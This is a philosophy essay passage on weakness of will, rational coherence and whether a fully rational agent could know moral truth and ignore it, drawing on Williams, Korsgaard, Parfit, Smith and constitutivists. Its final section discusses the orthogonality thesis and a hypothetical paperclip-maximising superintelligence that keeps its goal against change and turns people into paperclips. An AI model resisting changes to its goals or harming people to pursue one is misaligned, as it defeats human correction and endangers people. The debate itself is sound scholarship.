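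Examples also count against the claim that moral reasons *always* prevail. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons people with pressing claims on him to go and paint. Many people think that he wrongs those he abandons, but aren't sure that he ought, all things considered, to have stayed. A defender of the claim can say that people who react this way are merely glad to have the paintings, or don't really think he acted wrongly.

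The translator needs only a weaker premise, that the moral reasons outweigh her other reasons *in this case*. This is easy to believe if she could borrow the rent from her sister, and she can believe it and still think that Gauguin was right to go.

### Huckleberry Finn

Coherence can also favour the wrong act. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him until he decides to report Jim, and he sets off in a canoe to do it. Two men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says the man is white and lets them think the man has smallpox so that they will stay away. Afterwards Huck feels bad because he is sure he has done wrong.

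Nomy Arpaly calls this "inverse akrasia". Metapsychology's review of her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue* explains that Huck differs from the usual akratic person because he judges badly and does the right thing. Jonathan Bennett had earlier read the story as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and his bad morality, but Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than that. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and he responds to that, even though he has never concluded that Jim has a right to be free.

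Arpaly also thinks that acting against one's judgement can be more rational than following it. She describes Emily, who has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy, because the work doesn't suit her talents or what she wants from life. She leaves, although she doesn't recognise these as good reasons to leave and thinks she ought to stay. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from the book which says that a person who follows her best judgement may be significantly irrational in cases where acting akratically would make her "only trivially so". Arpaly treats a judgement about what to do as one attitude among many. People can reach it carelessly, while responding through their feelings and habits to reasons that they have overlooked.

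Defenders of the enkratic requirement reply that Huck and Emily are still incoherent. Broome notes that Arpaly defends Huck by pointing out how well his decision fits his *other* attitudes, which doesn't remove the conflict with his belief. Arpaly needn't deny this. A person can be more rational than she would otherwise have been without being fully rational, and Arpaly concedes by using the word "trivially" that something is wrong. Broome and Arpaly may therefore disagree only about how much a single conflict matters when a person's other attitudes support what she does.

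Huck's story also helps show the appeal of the wide-scope reading. The narrow-scope reading implies that as long as he believes he ought to turn Jim in, rationality requires him to intend to. On the wide-scope reading, he can restore coherence either by forming that intention or by giving up the belief, and giving up the belief is plainly better.

It isn't clear that Huck violates the requirement. After the men leave, he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest. He seems to still think that helping Jim is wrong, but no longer that this settles what he ought to do. If so, he has rejected the premise that connects "wrong" with "ought", and his attitudes may be coherent. He needn't be weak-willed either. Yao argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that strength of will is a virtue like diligence,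 which people can show even while acting against their best judgement.

### Does coherence have authority of its own?

In Broome's example, fashion prescribes that men don't wear bell-bottom trousers, but it doesn't follow that a man has any reason not to wear them. Likewise, a conflict between the translator's attitudes may not itself be a reason to change one of them. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) could find no satisfactory argument that it is.

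Kolodny (2005) goes further in *Why be rational?* and argues that there is no general reason to comply with rational requirements. He thinks such reasons would lead to bootstrapping, since not all the requirements have wide scope. It is also unclear what the reasons could be, and people don't usually treat rational requirements as reasons when they decide what to do. If the translator returns the money, she will probably do so because it is the client's, and it would be strange for her to do it to make her attitudes consistent.

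Kolodny explains the pressure she feels in another way. She believes she has conclusive reason to return the money, so from her point of view the requirement is only to do what she has conclusive reason to do. This explains why incoherence bothers the incoherent person, but it doesn't fully explain why it bothers anyone else. A friend who thinks she has no reason to return the money can still tell her that it is irrational to believe she ought to return it without intending to.

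Some philosophers have tried to explain why we should be coherent by appealing to something else that matters. Michael Bratman appeals to the value of governing oneself, which requires plans and judgements that fit together. But it isn't obvious that everyone always has a reason to govern herself. If Ava can't give up her belief, it would be much better if she failed to act on it.

Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), avoid the problem by explaining incoherence in terms of reasons. On Kiesewetter's account, attitudes are incoherent when at least one of them is bound to go against the person's available reasons. If the translator's evidence supports the belief that she ought to return the money, then her reasons support intending to return it, and she is wrong not to intend to. If her evidence doesn't support the belief,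 she is wrong to have it. Either way, she has failed to respond to her reasons, so there is no need to find a further reason for her to be coherent.

The main objection is that two attitudes can clash even though a person's reasons permit each of them. Suppose your reasons for going to Paris and for staying at home are equally good. They permit you to intend to go, and also to intend not to go. Broome argues that you could form both intentions without failing to respond to your reasons, but you would clearly be irrational. Kiesewetter can reply that conflicting plans waste time and money, which gives people a reason to avoid them. Lord thinks that forming an intention can change what a person has reason to do. Both replies are plausible in many cases, but Broome can point to unusual ones in which conflicting intentions would be useful, for example by leading you to prepare for both outcomes.

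Misleading evidence raises a similar problem for the explanation of akrasia. Everyone Huck trusts has told him that people ought to return runaway slaves, so his evidence may support the belief that he ought to turn Jim in. But what he knows about Jim may still give him decisive reason to help. If both are true, neither his belief nor his intention to help goes against his reasons, yet the two conflict. Kiesewetter and Lord would have to say either that this conflict isn't irrational or that Huck's evidence doesn't support his belief, which is possible, since he also knows Jim.

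Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) and Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons?* defend a third position, on which coherence and responsiveness to reasons are both genuine kinds of rationality and neither reduces to the other. A baseball fan who overestimates the evidence that her team will win today believes something her evidence doesn't support, but she doesn't realise this, so none of her attitudes need conflict. Her mistake is different from that of someone who believes her team will win and also believes the evidence is against it.

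This position has problems too. If there are two kinds of rationality, they could conflict, and it would be unclear which to follow. The wide-scope reading reduces this problem, because it lets a person's reasons determine which attitude she should change. Worsnip also has to say what all incoherent combinations have in common. He has proposed that they are hard to maintain once a person is fully aware of them. That fits contradictory beliefs well, but it doesn't fit Sam, who is fully aware that he is drinking wine he thinks he shouldn't drink. Unless Worsnip can show that even Sam is disposed to change his mind or his plans, he has to deny either that Sam's state is possible or that it is incoherent.

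Despite these difficulties, Worsnip seems right that incoherence is a fault of its own. When the translator judges that she ought to return the £200 but doesn't intend to, two friends who disagree about whether she should return it can both see what is wrong. To work out which attitude she should give up, they would have to look beyond the conflict and discuss the client, the rent and whose money it is.

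## Could a fully rational agent know the moral truth and ignore it?

The translator's friends can criticise her because her own attitudes conflict. They could not criticise someone in this way if his attitudes were all consistent with one another, however badly he behaved. David Hume thought such a person could not be criticised as irrational at all.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that desires can't be true or false, because they don't represent anything. A desire is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief. For example, a man may want to run because he mistakes the cat for a burglar, or want to take a medicine because he wrongly believes it works. Even then, Hume says, the mistake is in the belief. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's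 own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort.

This claim goes further than the Humean theory of motivation, because it implies that nobody's ultimate desires are open to rational criticism.

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own values together with the non-normative facts. She discusses an extreme example from Allan Gibbard, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun above everything else. He knows how much his victims suffer, reasons perfectly, and feels no sympathy for them. Street therefore accepts that Caligula has most reason to torture people.

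Street tries to make this easier to believe by pointing out how strange a perfectly coherent Caligula would be. Real torturers usually want other things as well, such as friends or self-respect, and so may have reasons to stop. This Caligula would be more like an alien than a Roman emperor, so our intuitions about human beings may not apply to him. Street also suggests that people who insist he has a reason to stop may be thinking of moral reasons, which could differ from what he has most reason to do overall. She can still call him cruel and hold that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up.

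Street doesn't believe in moral truths that are independent of everyone's values. To test moral realism, we have to add to the Caligula example that there is such a truth and that he knows it. In this version, Caligula agrees that torture is wrong and can explain why, but he continues to torture people.

### Williams's argument

Bernard Williams's 1979 article "Internal and External Reasons" contains the best-known argument that someone like Caligula has no reason to stop. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her present motives. On this view, a person can want to do something without having a reason to do it. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol from a bottle that he thinks contains gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he has no reason to,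 because he would lose the desire if he knew it was petrol.

Williams takes deliberation to include more than correcting beliefs and finding means to ends. A person may also work out how to fit several aims together, decide which of two things she cares about more, or imagine an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it. Many people who seem indifferent to others therefore have reasons to treat them better. A translator who says she doesn't care about her client might find that she does when she pictures him going through his bank statement.

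Caligula has already pictured everything, and enjoyed it. On the standard reading of Williams, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the argument applies to him like this:

1. If the victim's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop, then under some conditions it could motivate him to stop, and so explain why he did.
2. Nothing can motivate a person without the help of some desire.
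3. Caligula has no desire that could lead him to stop, even if he deliberated perfectly.
4. So the victim's pain is not a reason for him to stop.

The first line already ties reasons to possible motivation, so the argument has no force against anyone who denies that tie. The second is the Humean theory of motivation, which many philosophers reject. (Williams may also have intended a different argument that doesn't need it.)

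Another of Williams's challenges doesn't depend on these premises. He described a man who treats his wife badly and sees nothing in himself that would give him a reason to change. We can tell this man that he is selfish, brutal and ungrateful, and that it would be better if he were nicer to her. Williams asked what we would add by also saying that he has a reason to be nicer.

### Korsgaard on the limits of reason

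Christine Korsgaard, in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), agrees that a reason must be able to motivate a person insofar as he is rational. But she thinks we can conclude nothing about Caligula from this until we know what being rational involves.

Williams assumed that reason can only lead people from motives they have to new ones. Suppose instead, as Kant thought, that a principle of reason requires people to take account of others, whatever they themselves want. Then every rational person can act on this principle, and if Caligula doesn't, he is irrational. Similarly, if a man accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion, the fault is his, and we wouldn't decide that the conclusion follows only for people disposed to believe it.

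Korsgaard notes that rage, passion, depression, grief and illness can prevent people from responding to reasons they have. So if a consideration doesn't motivate someone, that alone never shows that it isn't a reason for him.

Williams later granted that if moral requirements were part of rational deliberation, everyone would have a reason to follow them, even on his own account. But he said that this conclusion needed an argument. The exchange seems to have ended there, with Korsgaard having shown that Williams assumed a limit on what reason can do, but not yet that reason can do more.

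### Parfit on agony

Derek Parfit denied that reasons depend on motivation. In *On What Matters* (2011) he describes a person who knows that a future event will cause her a period of agony. She has thought carefully about what it will be like, but still has no desire to avoid it, and the agony won't interfere with anything else she wants. If all reasons come from a person's present desires, she has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought this was obviously false, because what agony is like gives anyone a reason to avoid it.

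A defender of desire-based reasons could answer that she will want the agony to stop once it begins. But he then has to explain why a desire she doesn't yet have gives her a reason now. If he says that future desires matter whether or not she cares about them now, he has accepted a reason that doesn't depend on her present desires.

Parfit's other famous example is a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Street replied that our verdict on him depends on how we fill in the story. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, as Tuesday begins, and he bitterly regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier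 and later selves are then effectively in conflict. A Humean might criticise him for this conflict without saying that his desires are mistaken. If he instead doesn't mind the operation even while it is happening, it is less clear that he is in agony.

These are good replies to the story about Tuesdays, but they are less effective against Parfit's simpler case, in which the person's desires don't depend on the calendar and needn't change at midnight. A Humean can say that no recognisable human being would be like her, which is probably true. But the Humean theory still implies that if such a person existed, she would have no reason to press a button that would prevent her own agony.

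Even if Parfit is right about this, the agony in Caligula's case is other people's. Parfit thought that their suffering also gives us reasons, because it is as bad for them as ours is for us. Someone who shared Sidgwick's doubts could accept the claim about one's own pain and question this one. Parfit also didn't claim that learning about these reasons would change what Caligula does. He insisted that whether a fact counts in favour of an act is a separate question from whether it motivates anyone. On his view, Caligula may be making a terrible mistake and may keep making it for the rest of his life.

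### Would all fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tied reasons to what people would want if they were fully informed and their desires were coherent. The imagined Caligula, who tortures for fun, already meets these conditions, so Smith also relied on his claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same basic desires. If they would, and if those desires excluded torture for fun, Caligula could not be fully rational.

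To rule out relativism, Smith needed every possible rational being to converge on the same desires, however different their original desires were. Convergence among all actual people wouldn't be enough. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines a world in which everyone wants only for there to be as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be a coincidence, because people in another possible world might all want something else, and what was good would then vary from world to world.

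He thought moral argument could bring this about. When a reasonable person changes her mind about what is desirable, her desires tend to change too. In 1994 he expected people's moral beliefs, and with them their desires, to grow more alike as religious belief declined and people became better at critical thinking.

Smith now calls this attempt a failure. To explain why, he invents two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds grounds to reject them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Smith can't say that the better reasoner is the one who started from true premises about what is desirable, because on his theory those truths depend on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. In 1994 he suggested that people who prevented agreement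 would be guilty of intellectual arrogance or group-think, but he now admits that he couldn't explain what these were without assuming the answer.

Shinger and Shcanlon at least agree that torturing people for fun is bad. If coherent reasoning doesn't guarantee agreement between them, there is little reason to expect it to change Caligula's mind.

In the same paper, Smith tries another route to a more limited convergence. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off its host, for example, so a good parasite is one that does this well. Smith thinks that agents are also such a kind, and argues along these lines:

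1. Agents form beliefs and use them to satisfy their desires. The best agents have the greatest capacity to do what they have most reason to do, and would do it in the widest range of circumstances.
2. An agent does this less dependably if he is willing to damage his own future abilities or frustrate his own future desires.
3. He also does it less dependably if other agents are willing to interfere with him.
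4. So ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and all of them want everyone to have the abilities that agents need and want not to interfere with anyone.
5. What ideal agents must want gives every agent a reason, whatever he happens to want himself.

If Smith's argument works, Caligula has a reason not to torture, because torture interferes with people about as badly as anything can. But he also has reasons to do whatever else he likes, and Smith admits that the argument leaves the relative weight of these reasons vague. Smith also postpones arguing that no rival account of ideal agents is better than his.

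The fourth step is the difficult one. Caligula can accept that he would get what he wants more dependably if *other people* wanted not to interfere with him. It doesn't follow that he would get it more dependably if *he* wanted not to interfere with them, particularly since he wants to torture them. Smith replies that an agent who relies on being more powerful than others is in a fragile position, because he might not have been more powerful. But this gives Caligula a reason to worry about assassins and to hope that other people don't want to interfere with him. Smith's standard describes a community of agents who can rely on each other, and Caligula could agree that it is the best community without wanting to belong to it.

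Smith's ideal agents have self-control, the capacity to bring themselves to do what they believe they have most reason to do when their desires pull the other way. His example is a man who pinches himself whenever this happens, because the pain makes him want to act as he thinks he should. If Caligula accepted the argument and had a capacity like this, he might stop. But the argument alone wouldn't be enough, and he isn't described as having any self-control.

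### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Korsgaard tried to show that Caligula is already committed to valuing his victims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantians like her think that our reasons to be moral come from our nature as rational agents and not from our interests or desires. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is long, but its main steps are these:

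1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason.
2. People find reasons in their conceptions of who they are. The translator has some reasons because she is a translator, and others because she is a friend or a sister.
3. She could give up any of these identities, but if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs some such identity because she is a reflective being, or in Korsgaard's terms, because of her humanity. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
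5. Reasons are public. If her humanity is a source of reasons for her, it is also a source of reasons for others, and theirs is for her.
6. So she must value everyone's humanity, and can't treat other people as mere tools.

The argument starts from the fact that Caligula acts for reasons. If it succeeded, he would only seem coherent, because by torturing people he would deny the value of something he relies on whenever he makes a decision.

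The fourth and fifth steps are the doubtful ones. Caligula may need to be a reflective being in order to value anything, but it doesn't follow that he must value being one for its own sake. He also needs oxygen in order to value anything, and he needn't value oxygen for its own sake. He can also reject the publicity of reasons, accepting that his victim's pain gives her a reason to escape but denying that it gives him a reason to let her go. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to attack her queen without having any reason to help.

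Korsgaard replies that people can't hear words in a language they know as mere noise. If someone calls your name, you stop. She argues that when you ask a tormentor how he would like it if someone did the same to him, you make him think of your pain as something that matters. This describes most people well, perhaps including many cruel ones, but it is only a response that people usually have. Caligula understands everything his victims say, and he enjoys tormenting them partly because he understands it.

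### Agents and "shmagents"

J. David Velleman gives a different account of acting, on which agents aim to make sense to themselves. In his replies to critics in the *Symposium on How We Get Along*, he explains that an act's making sense isn't sufficient, since the agent must also have some motive for it. One of his critics, Clark, objects that a person could want each particular act to make sense without having a general aim of doing intelligible things. Someone looking for her keys wants to find them, but it would be odd to say that she also has a general aim of finding things.

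Velleman connects this aim to morality only indirectly. He thinks people who have to make sense to themselves and each other tend to develop more moral ways of living over time. Caligula is a problem for any stronger claim, because his conduct makes perfect sense given his tastes.

Constitutivists like Korsgaard and Velleman hope to find standards that bind people simply because they are agents. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objected that this could not work, whatever the standards were. The rules of chess tell a player how to move her knight, but they matter only to someone who has a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. The shmagent can grant that nobody can act without aiming to constitute himself as a unified agent, and still ask why he should act. To answer him, the constitutivist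 would need a reason to be an agent, and the rules of agency can't provide one.

Velleman replied that the shmagent's question answers itself, because anyone who asks why he should be an agent is asking for a reason, and what counts as a reason depends on the aim of agency. He also thinks the aim of self-understanding supports itself, because it makes sense to have it. Critics doubt this last claim, since a person could deliberate exactly as Velleman describes and still conclude that the aim was arbitrary.

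In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) developed the first part of this reply by pointing out two differences between agency and chess. First, agency covers everything people do intentionally, including playing chess, giving it up, and wondering whether to take up bridge. Second, nobody can step outside agency to decide whether to be an agent, the way a chess player can leave the board to decide whether chess is worth her time. Weighing the reasons for and against being an agent is itself an exercise of agency. Even someone considering suicide exercises his agency when he asks whether he has good enough reason to go on.

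Ferrero therefore thinks that the shmagent can't raise a real objection. If he is asking for reasons, he is already an agent. If he is truly indifferent to reasons, he isn't making a challenge, even if he recites Enoch's speech.

Enoch had anticipated some of this, and suggested that a person who can't stop being an agent might still take part half-heartedly or under protest. People can do this with chess. A prisoner forced to play at gunpoint might make only legal moves and not care about winning. But he is pretending to play, and Ferrero points out that pretending is intentional. So a person who pretended to be an agent would still be an agent while pretending. People do sometimes resent the effort of acting rationally, but the standards still apply to them when they do.

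In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein defends constitutivism without relying on the claim that agency is inescapable. He thinks people can escape agency, but that they can't intelligibly ask what they ought to do from a standpoint outside it.

This is a strong reply to Enoch's original question, but Ferrero accepts that it disarms the shmagent without refuting him. He compares it to arguments against scepticism about the external world, which may show only that we can't consistently give up a belief, not that the belief is true. He doesn't think this limitation matters much, because it would be enough for him if nobody who reasons could rationally accept the sceptic's conclusion.

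The more serious difficulty is that Caligula isn't a shmagent. He forms plans, considers objections to them, and can explain why he prefers one instrument to another. The agency that Ferrero shows to be inescapable is roughly the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether any moral standards follow from it. If agency means only this, Caligula has it, and no one has derived a ban on torture from it. If agency also means valuing everyone's humanity, such a ban may follow, but then Caligula is an example of someone who lives without agency in that sense. Several critics have accused constitutivists of switching between the two meanings, using the first to show that nobody can escape agency and the second to reach moral conclusions.

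Caligula can therefore still ask a version of Enoch's question that Ferrero's reply doesn't address, which is why he should be an agent of the richer kind. His question is intelligible because he is already an agent of the thinner kind.

### Irrational by definition

A realist can avoid these difficulties by saying that rationality includes responding correctly to one's reasons. If the victim's pain is a decisive reason to stop, and Caligula knows about the pain but doesn't stop, he isn't fully rational. So no fully rational agent could know about such a reason and ignore it.

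As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if "fully rational" just means "motivated by all one's reasons", the claim that fully rational people act on their reasons is trivial, and places no limits on what those reasons could be. If there were a decisive reason to make as much helium as possible, fully rational people would make helium. This may be a perfectly good definition of "rational", but it doesn't help us predict what Caligula will do when he hears that he isn't fully rational, because he might not care.

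The realist can get a little further by combining the definition with the enkratic requirement. Caligula knows that torture is wrong, but if he is coherent and intends to torture, he can't believe that he ought, all things considered, to stop. He must think that moral requirements don't settle what he ought to do. If moral reasons are decisive, he is wrong about this, so he doesn't know the whole truth about what he ought to do, even though he makes no mistake about non-normative facts or logic.

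Suppose someone now convinces him of the rest of it. If he remains coherent, he will intend to stop. Here, full knowledge and full rationality seem to guarantee that a person at least intends to do right.

But they guarantee it only because we have assumed that he remains coherent. Caligula might come to believe that he ought to stop and carry on anyway, as Sam carries on drinking his wine. He would then be akratic, and his critics could also call him incoherent. Whether he would stop or become akratic depends on whether his judgements about what he ought to do influence what he intends. In most people they do, to some extent. We didn't need to mention this influence when we described Caligula, because his values and intentions already agreed.

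By calling Caligula irrational, we can still tell others that he is making a mistake and that his contentment is no reason to copy him. Parfit would have been satisfied with that. But it is less useful to a prisoner who hopes a sound argument will make Caligula release him.

### Superintelligent machines

The same dispute arises about a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and whose only final goal is to make paperclips. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, the machine could turn people into paperclips without being any less intelligent for it.

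Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives three conditions for moral knowledge to keep a sufficiently intelligent agent from ignoring the moral truth. There must be an objectively true morality, any such agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. The last condition is stronger than judgement internalism, which allows other motives to outweigh the moral one.

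Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence could recognise that its goal was bad, because it would be better than humans at ethical reasoning. Häggström replies that a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips would judge any change of goal by that existing goal, and changing would usually mean fewer paperclips. He admits this is slightly circular, since it assumes such a fixed goal is possible.

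Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together with other kinds of intelligence. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths also have cognitive deficits. If he is right, an amoral superintelligence could be unlikely, though not impossible.

Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about its conclusions. The machine might write excellent ethics papers and still aim only to make paperclips. Internalists could deny that it made real moral judgements, but that is a claim about concepts and wouldn't stop the machine from pursuing its aim. Dung adds that developers can already train systems to pursue almost any reward skilfully, but he leaves open whether this would hold for systems with abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

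Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, likewise separates the capacity for moral reasoning from the intention to do what is right. Lu thinks an AI would need both, as well as the ability to revise its own principles, to have an ethics of its own. This distinction allows for a machine that can reason about morality but doesn't intend to do what is right, though it doesn't establish whether training would produce one.
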